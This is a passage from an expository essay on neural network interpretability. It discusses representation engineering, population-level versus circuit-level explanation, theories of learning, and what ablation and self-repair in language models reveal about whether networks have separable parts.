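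The best reply comes from a real language model. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters that Meta trained on ordinary text. The model reuses a single mechanism for base-ten addition across months, weekdays and hours, rather than having a separate circle for each, with 12, seven and 24 positions. When asked which month comes six months after August, it presumably adds 8 and 6 to get 14, then converts that to February. Burnston's contextualism requires parts like this, which do the same job in several contexts. Such a part allows predictions about sums nobody has tried, as long as the model keeps using it for them.

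This answers the objection about size better than the objection about the task. Llama is many thousands of times larger than Nanda and colleagues' network and learned to add while learning many other things, but the task is still addition. Nanda and colleagues could check their account against the correct answer for all 12,769 pairs. When a language model judges whether a joke would offend someone, nobody can list the correct answers, so a researcher would have to find out what the model is computing as well as how.

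## Two intermediate positions: describing populations and explaining learning

People who doubt that anyone can rebuild a language model neuron by neuron have two alternatives to treating it as an undivided whole. Some describe the activity of whole populations of units and largely ignore how the units are connected. Others largely set aside the trained network and explain the training that produced it. Both groups agree with holists that single units explain little by themselves, but they also think networks have an order that people can describe and use.

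### Connections or spaces

In 2021 the philosopher David Barack and the neuroscientist John Krakauer distinguished two ways of explaining thought. They named the first after Charles Sherrington, who had explained reflexes by tracing connections from neuron to neuron. On the Sherringtonian view, we can explain thought in the same way, by describing how each neuron transforms the signals it receives and passes the result along particular connections. They named the second after John Hopfield, who showed how a network can compute through the joint activity of its units. On the Hopfieldian view, movements through a space of population activity explain thought, much as van Gelder had explained networks by paths through such a space. Barack and Krakauer also require that places in the space represent something, and that the brain use these representations to produce behaviour.

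In one of their examples, monkeys watch a cloud of dots, some of which drift together, and then move their eyes in the direction of the drift. In the Sherringtonian account, neurons in the visual area MT signal movement, neurons in a parietal area add up these signals, and the monkey moves its eyes when the total reaches a threshold. But many of the parietal neurons don't individually add up the signals, and the running total appears only when researchers combine the neurons' activity. A Hopfieldian would say that the state of the whole population moves along an axis towards one choice or the other.

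Both views accept that neurons and populations matter, but they differ over which comes first in the explanation. When a ball breaks a window, the speed of the ball and the brittleness of the glass explain the break, and the molecules of the glass explain the brittleness. Barack and Krakauer compare the connections between neurons to the molecules. The connections explain how the population behaves, and the population's behaviour explains the thought.

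Their favourite case is a memory experiment in which monkeys saw two pictures and later had to recognise them or pick them out. Researchers estimated how many independent ways the activity of a group of prefrontal neurons varied, and found fewer on trials the monkeys got wrong. The drop depended on neurons that respond to combinations of conditions.

Exclusive-or shows why extra dimensions help. No weighted sum of the two inputs can compute it, but with a third coordinate, *C*, which is 1 only when *A* and *B* are both 1, the sum *A* + *B* − 2*C* gives the right answer. Barack and Krakauer argue that the number of dimensions belongs to the population and not to any neuron in it, so a Sherringtonian cannot give this explanation. That does not seem to follow, because the third coordinate is just the AND unit from the exclusive-or network, with its two incoming connections and its threshold,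 and someone who knows the wiring also knows where the extra dimension comes from.

### Finding a direction and using it

In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues brought the Hopfieldian view to AI. They saw mechanistic interpretability, which studies neurons and circuits, as the Sherringtonian approach, and proposed studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead. Hendrycks, who co-wrote the paper, and Hiscott later argued against explaining models by neurons and circuits.

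The method has two stages, reading and control. To read honesty, for example, researchers write two instructions, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world and the other telling it to pretend to be a dishonest one. They follow both with the same statement, run the model on each version, and record the activations in a chosen layer at the same point in the text. If *h*₊ is the list of activations for the honest version and *h*₋ the list for the dishonest one, the difference, scaled to a length of 1, is

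*d* = (*h*₊ − *h*₋) ÷ |*h*₊ − *h*₋|.

They repeat this for other statements, and between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough. They then reverse the sign of every other difference and apply principal component analysis, which Elman had used on his hidden units. The direction in which the differences vary most is the reading vector, *v*. The signs are reversed because principal component analysis measures variation around the average. If all the differences pointed the same way, their shared direction would be part of the average, and the analysis would miss it. The analysis also cannot distinguish *v* from −*v*, so researchers use a few labelled examples to decide which of the two means "honest".

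For a concept such as happiness, Zou and colleagues give the model prompts that describe different scenarios and ask it how much happiness each contains. By default, they record the activations at the last word fragment, just before the model answers.

To read a new text, they multiply its activations by *v*, entry by entry, and add up the results:

score = *h* · *v*.

To control the model, they change the activations while it runs. The simplest change adds a multiple of the vector,

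*h*′ = *h* + *cv*,

where a positive *c* should make the model more honest and a negative one less. Another change removes the direction altogether:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*.

A third pushes the activations further in whichever direction along *v* they already point.

An invented layer with two units illustrates all this. Suppose the honest and dishonest versions of two statements produce the activations below. The difference within each pair is (3, 4), which has length 5, so *v* is (0.6, 0.8).

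| Version | Activations | Score | After adding 5*v* | After removing *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1, honest | (9, 1) | 6.2 | (12, 5) | (5.28, −3.96) |
| Statement 1, dishonest | (6, −3) | 1.2 | (9, 1) | (5.28, −3.96) |
| Statement 2, honest | (1, 8) | 7.0 | (4, 12) | (−3.2, 2.4) |
| Statement 2, dishonest | (−2, 4) | 2.0 | (1, 8) | (−3.2, 2.4) |

Honesty can't be identified from either unit alone, because each unit's activation is higher for one of the dishonest versions than for one of the honest ones. The scores easily separate the honest versions from the dishonest ones. Adding 5*v* to the activations for a dishonest version gives the activations for the honest version of the same statement, and removing *v* makes the activations for the two versions identical.

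Adding 5*v* also pushes the activations that were already honest well beyond where they started. Zou and colleagues consider this a drawback of the reading vector, which is the same whatever the input. They got stronger control by running each new input with both instructions and using the difference between the two sets of activations. This takes extra computation for every input, so they also trained small changes to the weights that have a similar effect.

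### Whether a direction is a part

The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) contrasts the method with attempts to break a network into individual units. But a direction resembles a part in most ways that matter to the analytic-synthetic method. Researchers can describe its role in a sentence, remove it, and put it back.

Zou and colleagues recommend these same tests, because a score that predicts honesty shows only a correlation. They suggest also strengthening or weakening the direction to see whether behaviour changes, removing it to see whether the behaviour depends on it, and restoring it after a complete removal to see whether it is enough to bring the behaviour back. They compare the last two tests to lesion studies in neuroscience and rescue experiments in genetics. The ten directions in Nanda and colleagues' addition network were parts of this sort,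 and Olah and colleagues had already defined features as directions.

Zou and colleagues even put "decomposition" on their own, top-down side when they list contrasts between the two approaches. They mean repeatedly breaking a large problem into smaller ones by identifying subsystems. Barack and Krakauer likewise expect a Hopfieldian to divide a mental function into subfunctions, which Bechtel and Richardson would call a functional decomposition. When researchers then assign a subfunction to a direction, they are localizing it, though in a space of activity rather than in a group of cells. Representation engineering is therefore an analytic method that works with larger parts.

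However, this analysis usually stops early, with no synthesis to check it. Finding a direction for honesty is like Broca's finding an area for speech, because it identifies what carries the property but not how the network computes it or what later layers do with it.

Researchers also need further evidence before treating a direction as a part of the network, because principal component analysis returns a direction for any contrast, even one between prompts about two unrelated topics. Zou and colleagues report that the first component sometimes captures a superficial way in which a small sample of prompts happens to vary. And since researchers choose the contrast, they are unlikely to discover a property that nobody has thought of, such as the waves that Nanda and colleagues noticed.

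### What the geometry leaves out

Even an accurate map of population activity may not explain how a network produces that activity. In neuroscience, for example, a neural manifold is the region of activity space that a population's activity occupies, often a simple shape such as a ring. In *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition*, Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023) say that a manifold by itself is "only a descriptive model" and point out that quite different wiring can produce the same shape.

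*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) warns that the map may also include information that the network never uses. Elman's direction for subject number had already raised this worry.

Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, found a real case of this. They trained a network of 50 units to judge moving coloured dots by either colour or movement, depending on a cue. The correct response was "right" for red dots or rightward movement, and "left" for green dots or leftward movement. To do this well, the network has to ignore colour on movement trials and movement on colour trials.

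Earlier researchers had studied networks and monkeys on the same task by finding directions that correlated with colour and with movement. They saw hardly any suppression of the irrelevant property. This suggested that large networks solve the task in a way not found in small circuits, which is roughly what a holist would expect.

Langdon and Engel instead fitted the network's activity and answers with a small circuit of eight nodes, two each for the cue, colour, movement and choice. Each node corresponded to a pattern of activity across the 50 units, and the nodes could excite or inhibit one another. The circuit accounted for 96 percent of the variation in the network's activity on test data. Its cue nodes inhibited the nodes for the irrelevant property. The fit had not used the network's weights, but when Langdon and Engel examined them, they found nearly the same pattern of connections,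 with a correlation of 0.89. Weakening the connections that suppressed colour made the network respond to colour on movement trials, as the small circuit predicted.

They also compared two directions in the network's activity that represent movement. The first came from a decoder, a formula fitted to read the movement from the activity as accurately as possible. The signal along this direction was strong even on colour trials, but stimulating the network along it hardly changed the network's choices. The second came from the eight-node circuit. Its signal was much weaker on colour trials, and stimulating the network along it shifted the choices as stronger rightward movement would have.

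Zou and colleagues partly answer this. They accept that a direction that works for reading may be useless for control, and they trust reading methods more when those methods also allow control. By that standard, they would reject the decoder's direction too. The standard excludes information that the network doesn't use, but it doesn't explain how the network computes the information it does use.

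A better reply is that researchers can find the circuit that produces the geometry. In the fruit fly, a small bump of activity moves around a ring of neurons as the fly turns, like a compass needle. Theorists had proposed a circuit for this more than 20 years before anyone could check it. In their proposal, neighbouring cells excite one another and sustain the bump, general inhibition allows only one bump at a time, and two other sets of cells move it left or right. Langdon and colleagues describe how biologists later traced the connections cell by cell and confirmed this mechanism, including the cells that move the bump. In mice, population activity forms a similar ring, but the cells themselves are scattered, and the circuit was still unknown when Langdon and colleagues wrote.

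*Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) suggests that the conflict may disappear when researchers follow signals over several steps. Local connections offer many parallel routes through a network, so processing can look distributed even though every step is local. Langdon and Engel's circuit supports this kind of compromise. Its parts are patterns over many units, as the Hopfieldians argued, but explaining it also requires the connections between those patterns, as the Sherringtonians argued.

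### A hundred lines of code

The other intermediate position starts from the fact that people already understand very well how to make neural networks. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that a programmer can use fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects. The trained network has millions of weights. Students can learn what the code does in a deep learning course, but Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt they grasped how the trained network tells a cat from a dog.

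Lillicrap and Kording explain the difference by compressibility. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well. Each rule helps a little, and however many a player has learned, the remaining ones together would still help a lot. Recognising objects is similar because the world is full of facts that follow from no principle. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. A network that relies on such facts has to store them. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could not readily compress networks for a standard image-recognition test below about 100,000 parameters, and that the compressed versions were no easier to understand.

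Lillicrap and Kording also reject the hope, common among neuroscientists, that a few summary quantities could describe a brain as temperature and pressure describe a gas. Atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces that go back to the animal's birth. They therefore recommend studying anatomy, development and learning rules, and asking how the brain "learns to work". In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) had made the related proposal that the brain reduces various measures of error, which differ between regions and change as it develops.

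Lillicrap and Kording argue from size much as Hendrycks and Hiscott do, but they draw a different conclusion. They doubt that any short description of a trained network would work, so they do not recommend describing it from the top down. They allow that researchers may one day find an intermediate language for trained networks, and they propose testing it by whether someone who knew it could write a powerful network without training it. Two years later, Cammarata and colleagues wrote curve detectors this way, though these are a very small part of an image classifier.

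The comparison between the code and the weights is slightly unfair, because the weights and the layout together determine everything the network does, whereas the same 100 lines of code would produce a different network from different photographs. A complete recipe also has to include the photographs, and Lillicrap and Kording admit that nobody can take those in as a whole. People understand how the network learns much better than they understand what it has learned.

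### A mechanics of learning

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Jamie Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory of how neural networks learn is emerging, and they propose to call it learning mechanics. Much as physicists predict how forces move objects, learning mechanics would predict how training changes a network's weights. They point to five kinds of progress: simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, limits in which a network becomes infinitely large, simple laws found by experiment, a better understanding of the settings that engineers choose before training, and patterns that recur across many networks.

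The theory mostly concerns aggregate quantities, such as those in the table. The learning rate, η, determines how far each training step moves the weights.

| Quantity | Regularity | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on new examples | Falls as a power law as the network, the data or the computation grows | Why the exponents have the values they do |
| Sharpness, the greatest curvature of the loss around the current weights | Rises during training to about 2/η and stays there | Why it rises in realistic networks |
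| Last-layer activations of an image classifier | Images of each class cluster together, and the class averages end up equally far apart | Why classes separate so regularly from layer to layer |
| Best learning rate | Stays almost constant as layers get wider, if engineers scale the other settings correctly | Why this already works at ordinary widths |

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a given factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. If ten times as much data reduces the loss by a tenth, the next tenfold increase will reduce the remaining loss by a tenth. The result in the last row has saved engineers a lot of money, because they can find the best learning rate on a small network and use it for a large one.

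The 2/η in the second row comes from a short calculation. Imagine a network with one weight, *x*, whose loss is ½*sx*², a curve with its lowest point at zero and a sharpness of *s*. The slope at *x* is *sx*, and a training step subtracts η times the slope, so the new weight is

*x* − η*sx* = (1 − η*s*)*x*.

With a learning rate η of 0.1, the limit 2/η is 20. If the sharpness is 15, each step multiplies the weight by −0.5, so it jumps from side to side but gets closer to zero. If the sharpness is 25, each step multiplies it by −1.5, so it jumps further away every time. In a real network, training need not fail when the sharpness passes 20, because the jumps push the weights towards flatter regions, which brings the sharpness down again. The sharpness therefore hovers near the limit when every training step uses all the data.

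Learning mechanics may also help to determine when networks develop separable parts. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate one with only three. Before training, the experimenters choose a constant by which to multiply the larger network's output. With a constant of 0.1, the weights change a great deal and the 200 neurons gather around the directions of the three they are imitating, so analysis would find groups of neurons that match the task. With a constant of 30, the loss also falls, but the neurons stay much as they were before training, because tiny changes to many weights are enough to correct the output. Theorists call the first kind of training "rich" and the second "lazy". In this small case, theory can predict how the constant affects whether analysis finds such groups.

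Simon and colleagues hope for a close partnership with mechanistic interpretability. They compare interpretability to biology and their own field to physics. They think interpretability is still mostly qualitative and rests on several assumptions, such as that features correspond to directions, that particular components carry them, and that complex computations consist of simpler ones. A theory of learning could show when these assumptions hold. But the theory still has no formal definition of a feature, and they expect it to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. In return, interpretability researchers can supply findings for the theory to explain.

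### What the recipe does not settle

Knowing the learning rule may still not help much in predicting what one particular trained network will do. Langdon and Engel trained 200 networks on the dots task from different random weights, until all of them performed about equally well. The circuits they found fell into three clusters. Circuits in the largest cluster treated left and right alike, while those in the other two were lopsided. A circuit taken from one cluster fitted the activity of networks in another significantly worse, so the differences were real. Yet networks in all three clusters suppressed the irrelevant property. The training procedure seems to have determined the general method, with chance determining the details.

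For some purposes the details matter most. Two models might each answer 99 percent of questions correctly, but one makes its mistakes at random while the other makes most of its mistakes on questions about drug doses. A law that predicts the average error would give the same value for both. Simon and colleagues accept limits like this, and say that a theory that described everything would be as useless as a map the size of the world.

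Running the same code on the same data with the same random numbers produces the same network, so in that sense the recipe fully determines the network. But rerunning it only gives the researcher a second copy of the network she wanted to explain.

Lillicrap and Kording would probably answer that the recipe is more useful. Trained weights are of little use beyond the task the network already performs, whereas someone who understands the layout, the learning rule and the measure of error can change them to build something new. This is a good reply for an engineer planning the next model, but it doesn't much help someone who has to decide whether the current one is safe to release.

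The best defence of the position is that explanations of learning and explanations of the trained network depend on each other. Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will help interpretability as evolution helps biology, where an organ is easier to understand once one knows how it came about. But biologists had described many organs before Darwin explained them. Similarly, Nanda and colleagues could trace the slow growth of their network's addition method only after they had taken the finished network apart and found the waves. Theorists have since worked on why networks learn waves for such tasks. Someone who had read only the training code would have had little reason to ask about waves, since nothing in the code refers to them.

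## What damaging one part of a network shows

The most direct way to find out what part of a network does is to damage it and see what goes wrong. Interpretability researchers call this ablation, and they do it by removing the part or neutralising it, for example by setting a unit's activation to zero. The result alone doesn't establish that a function belongs to one part or that it is spread over the whole network. But people tend to conclude the first when the damage impairs one ability and spares the others, and holists tend to conclude the second when the damage impairs nothing.

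A function can survive damage to any single part of a network without being spread over the whole network. Suppose a very small network outputs max(*a*, *b*), the larger of two numbers, and both are 1. Setting either number to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 makes the output 0. Removing one part at a time would therefore reveal no deficit, even though the output depends on just two parts, either of which can do the whole job.

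The table compares this network with two others, in which every part also has the value 1.

| Output | Remove *a* | Remove *b* | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(*a*, *b*) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of *a*, *b* and eight other parts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A third part, *c* | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average is closer to what people mean by a spread-out function. If the average had a thousand parts, losing one would lower the output by only 0.1 percent, too little to detect in a noisy experiment. Removing single parts would then give the same result in all three networks.

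### Opposite deficits from a single network

Researchers have a stronger tradition of inferring a specialised part from a specific deficit, especially when they find a double dissociation. For example, some patients with brain damage can read an invented word such as "mave" but misread irregular words such as "have", and others have the opposite problem. Many psychologists concluded that readers have two routes from print to speech, one for looking up whole words and one for applying rules to letters.

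Bechtel accepts that connectionists undermined this argument. In 1996 Plaut and colleagues published models of reading in which damage to a single network produced double dissociations, so a double dissociation does not by itself prove there are two separate pathways. But Bechtel denies that this helps the holist. He says damage in different places had different effects because different parts of the network did different things.

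The exclusive-or network of OR and AND units shows how both points can be right. Without the AND unit, the network is wrong only when both inputs are on, and without the OR unit, it is wrong only when exactly one is. The OR unit comes on for pairs as well as single inputs, but a researcher might infer from this double dissociation that the OR unit handles single inputs and the AND unit handles pairs. The network without the OR unit gets pairs right only because its output is always 0, which is the correct answer for pairs. The dissociation correctly shows that the two units differ, but it suggests the wrong function for each.

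### Lesions in a machine with a known design

To find out how badly such inferences can go wrong, researchers need a system they already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, chose the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari video game system. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulation to run old games. Electrical engineering students learn how such a processor works at every level, from transistors to adders to the cycle of fetching and executing instructions. Researchers can therefore check a method's results against the right answer, which nobody can yet do for a brain.

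Jonas and Kording tried several standard methods from neuroscience on the chip. For the lesions, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and ran the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They counted a game as failed if the chip never drew the game's first frame.

| Games lost | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

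No transistor is specialised for a game. Transistors carry out simple operations such as adding binary digits, and presumably Donkey Kong needed an operation during start-up that the other games did not. A neuroscientist who found a transistor that only Donkey Kong needed might mistakenly call it a Donkey Kong transistor. The 1,565 transistors that seemed not to matter are just as misleading, since nobody who knows the chip would say that their work is spread over the rest of it. Some of them may have had nothing to do before the first frame.

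A processor is one of the clearest examples of a machine that people can analyse into parts, so this study is weak evidence for holism. Jonas and Kording learned so little from the lesions because starting a game involves a great many operations at once. They think they would have learned more if they had also controlled the program, for instance by making the chip repeat one calculation at every step.

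### Selective units and removable layers

Researchers studying image classifiers had often drawn attention to units that respond mainly to one kind of object, and it was natural to assume that these units mattered most. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in three networks, one that classified handwritten digits and two that classified photographs. They gave each unit a score,

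selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) ÷ (μ₁ + μ₂),

where μ₁ is the unit's average activity for the class that excites it most and μ₂ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. They then set each unit to zero and measured how much worse the network did.

In the digit network, a unit's selectivity hardly predicted how much damage its loss did, with a correlation of 0.095. In the smaller photograph network the correlation was −0.428, so losing a more selective unit tended to do less harm, though most of this effect came from the early layers. In the larger photograph network, selective units were no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units might mislead people, but they measured selectivity only for whole classes, not for features such as curves.

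Overall accuracy can also be a poor measure of what a unit does. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reported that some units matter a good deal for particular classes but have little effect on the total. Suppose a test has 1,000 equally common classes, and removing a unit cuts accuracy on just one of them from 80 to 40 percent. Overall accuracy then falls by only 0.04 percentage points.

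Redundancy also makes the effects of damage harder to interpret. When Amjad and colleagues removed units one at a time in 2018, they got the same result as Morcos and colleagues, but when they removed many together, selectivity seemed to be mildly useful. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) cites this as an example of how hard it is to reason from single neurons to networks.

Morcos and colleagues had seen something similar in networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. They shuffled the training labels so that a network could only memorise the answers. The network did well until they had removed about the same share of its units as dropout had switched off, and then it got worse quickly. They had expected this, because a network can survive dropout by storing just enough copies of its information. If they had removed fewer units, the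 memories would have seemed to be spread evenly over all of them.

A network can also do without whole layers. According to *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), Veit and colleagues removed layers from trained image classifiers in 2016 and found that layers often did not depend on one another. The classifiers were residual networks. In these, as in transformers, each layer adds its output to a running total instead of replacing what came before.

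A simple case shows why this makes a network robust. Suppose each of three layers adds a tenth of the total it receives. An input of 1 becomes 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.331. Without one of the layers it becomes 1.21, only 9 percent less. The 1.331 consists of 1 from the input itself, 0.3 from the three paths through a single layer, 0.03 from the three paths through two layers, and 0.001 from the path through all three. Nearly all of the total comes from short paths, as Veit and colleagues also found in their networks. A network that survives the loss of a layer for this reason is hardly holistic, since each layer makes most of its contribution without the others.

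### Language models that compensate

In language models, losing one layer can also change what later layers do. McGrath and colleagues studied a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output for unrelated prompts, then compared two measures of the layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's most likely word. The total effect is how much that score changes when the layer is replaced and everything after it can respond.

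The total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, because the damage might also disrupt later layers. In one example, replacing attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more. Some late layers of neurons, which normally lower the favoured word's score, also lowered it less. At middle layers these changes together restored about 70 percent of what the score had lost.

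McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads, and most researchers now call it self-repair. It occurred even though DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected was the cause. The compensation was fairly local. Attention layers other than the one that compensated hardly changed, though more of them should have changed if every part of the model strongly affected every other part.

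Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads and tested the models on ordinary training text rather than factual prompts. They found self-repair in models of several sizes and families, but it was partial and noisy. A model might barely compensate for the loss of a head on one word and overcompensate for the same loss on another, doing better than it had before the damage. They doubted that a single mechanism could explain all the self-repair they found.

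Part of the explanation is that a model divides its running total by a measure of the total's size before it calculates its scores. Removing a head often makes the total smaller, so the model divides by less and everything left counts for more. Suppose a word has a score of 15, of which one head directly supplies 0.5, and removing the head raises the scaling by 2 percent. The new score is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed what it does. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as rough.

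A network's size also affects how well it compensates for damage. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six Pythia models in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. The models have between 410 million and 12 billion parameters and learned from the same data in the same order. They had to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads retrieve the right name and raise its score. Gupta and colleagues compared the models at the point where removing such heads would have cut Mary's lead over John by 0.5 if the rest of the model had not responded. The smallest model recovered 0.55, so Mary's lead ended up slightly larger than before the removal. In the largest model, the lead still fell by 0.38.

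Much of this difference came from heads that suppress whichever name the model favours. They reduced Mary's lead by about 1.1 in the smallest model and about 0.2 in the largest. They suppress the name less when the retrieving heads are removed, so the smallest model could regain much more of that lead. For this task, ablation therefore measures a head's importance more accurately in the larger models. It is an open question whether that holds for other tasks, or for models well beyond 12 billion parameters.

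### Backups and counterweights

The heads that hold back the favoured name are active in the undamaged model too, as are similar mechanisms elsewhere, so the word "repair" is misleading if it suggests a component that starts working only after damage. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the opposition disappeared and in some layers turned into support. This correction can't fully explain how networks compensate for damage, because GPT-2 compensates for lost heads without showing it.

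Deleting one part of a network cannot show whether another part is a backup, which starts working when the first part fails, or a counterweight, which opposes the first part all along. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron acts as either its backup or its counterweight.

| Head's contribution | Counterweight's contribution | Total | Backup's contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
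| 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.35 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In both cases, deleting the head raises the neuron's contribution by 0.7 and lowers the total by 0.3. Weakening the head by half distinguishes the two cases, because the counterweight's opposition falls by half while the backup's contribution stays the same.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, used graded interventions of this kind on four models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons step by step from their normal values to their values for the opposite answer, and measured what 81 later components contributed. The contributions of 68 components changed roughly in proportion to the signal, with 52 counteracting it and 16 passing it on.

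Ahmad and colleagues also point out that deleting a neuron changes its activation by an uncontrolled amount. If a neuron's activation is 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false counterpart, the neutral value is 4. Setting the activation to 0 not only silences the neuron but also pushes it towards "false", twice as far from neutral as a false statement would.

Most of this evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer, and the researchers chose components that promote or suppress words connected with truth and falsity, so the share of counterweights may be quite different for other tasks or components. Where the account holds, it supports the analytic-synthetic approach, because a counterweight has the same role before and after the damage and the network has not reorganised itself.

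### Sudden, lasting and two-sided damage

Damage to brains is also harder to interpret because brains keep changing after an injury. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) describes experiments on a brain region that zebra finches use for singing. Suddenly silencing the region disrupts the song at once, which suggests that the bird needs it to sing. Permanently destroying it disrupts the song only for a while, which suggests that the bird can sing without it. According to the paper, sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits downstream, so the immediate deficit does not measure what the region itself does.

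A bird may recover its song without recovering the old mechanism. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in a songbird's premotor circuit. The song was badly disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then became very similar to the original, but some of the circuit's activity remained abnormal.

Sudden damage made the finch's song region look more important than it was, but it often makes part of a language model look less important than it is, because other parts compensate. This self-repair happens while the model computes a single answer. A model with a missing head cannot relearn what it lost, because its weights stay the same. The finch's recovery is more like that of Hinton and colleagues' spelling network, which they damaged and then retrained.

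Damaging two parts of a network can settle questions that damaging only one cannot. *Methods matter*, a guide to lesion methods, discusses two brain areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus. Permanently losing one of them causes an animal only temporary difficulties, while losing both causes lasting ones. This is much like max(*a*, *b*), which stays high as long as either input is high.

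In Hu and colleagues' second case, which adds timing, a mouse has to wait briefly before making a movement. During the delay, activity on both sides of a frontal motor area predicts which movement it will make. Each side might maintain its own plan, both might hold copies, or each might need the other. In 2016 Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side. This disrupted its activity, which quickly returned to the planned pattern once the silencing stopped. When they silenced both sides, the pattern had not returned by the end of the delay.

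So each side can hold the plan and restore it in the other. Destroying one side would have shown only that the mouse could cope without it. Because the silencing was brief, the researchers could watch the plan return, and by also silencing both sides, they learned that the other side had restored it.

### Telling redundancy from spread

The same reasoning works for artificial networks. The first step is to compare the damage from removing parts at the same time to the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. These are equal for the average of ten parts, where removing one part causes a loss of 0.1 and removing two causes a loss of 0.2. For max(*a*, *b*), removing either input alone causes no loss, but removing both causes a loss of 1.

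Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, made this comparison in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. The model has three heads that copy the right name to the output. Removing them changed the name's lead by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing all eleven did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together. (Whether "backup" is the right word is unsettled. Rushing and Nanda note that these heads also copy names in other kinds of text, and Ahmad and colleagues found that several heads in this circuit behave as counterweights.)

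It is hard to know which parts to remove together. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and roughly 10¹⁶ sets of eleven. Nobody can test them all, even with an adversarial ablation, which searches for the most damaging combination. Gong and colleagues start from heads already known to matter. They measure how much removing each of the other 141 heads damages the model, first with the known heads in place and then with them gone, and look for heads whose removal does more damage in the second case. This method ranked a true backup above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model.

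Lashley believed that the effect of damage to his rats' cortex depended only on how much was missing. To test whether the same is true of the model, Gong and colleagues found other sets of three heads at similar depths whose removal disturbed it about as much. With these missing, the method ranked the backups no better than chance, so the backups were responding to the loss of particular heads and not to damage in general.

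A transformer computes its answer in one pass through its layers, so the equivalent of brief silencing in mice is to control which later components can respond. When Gong and colleagues removed the three copying heads and held the heads their method had picked out at their values from the undamaged model, the right name's lead fell sharply. Freezing a few heads would have made little difference if compensation had been spread thinly over the whole network.

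If a function really were spread out, removing any set of components of the same size would do about the same damage, the damage from removing several together would be close to the sum of the damage from removing each alone, and freezing any few would hardly matter. Even this would not establish strong holism, because an average would show the same pattern, and each part of an average still has its own role. A network whose parts had no roles of their own might well be fragile. In the network that checks whether an odd number of its 1,000 inputs are on, losing a single input that was on makes the answer wrong.

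What a network has learned can be spread evenly over one set of parts and still divide neatly into others, as the two-weight memory divides into a direction for each memory.

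## Whether a network has one natural set of parts

Analysts want to divide a network into its natural parts, or "at its joints", as Sharkey and colleagues put it. Neurons, heads and layers have mostly turned out to be poor candidates for those parts. A strong holist would say that a network has no natural parts. The main alternative is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and letting many directions share the same units. If that is right, networks do have natural parts, which are directions, as with the two memories that shared two weights.

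### Three features in two units

Suppose a layer has only two units but the network needs three features, A, B and C. It can place their directions 120 degrees apart, like the spokes of a wheel:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

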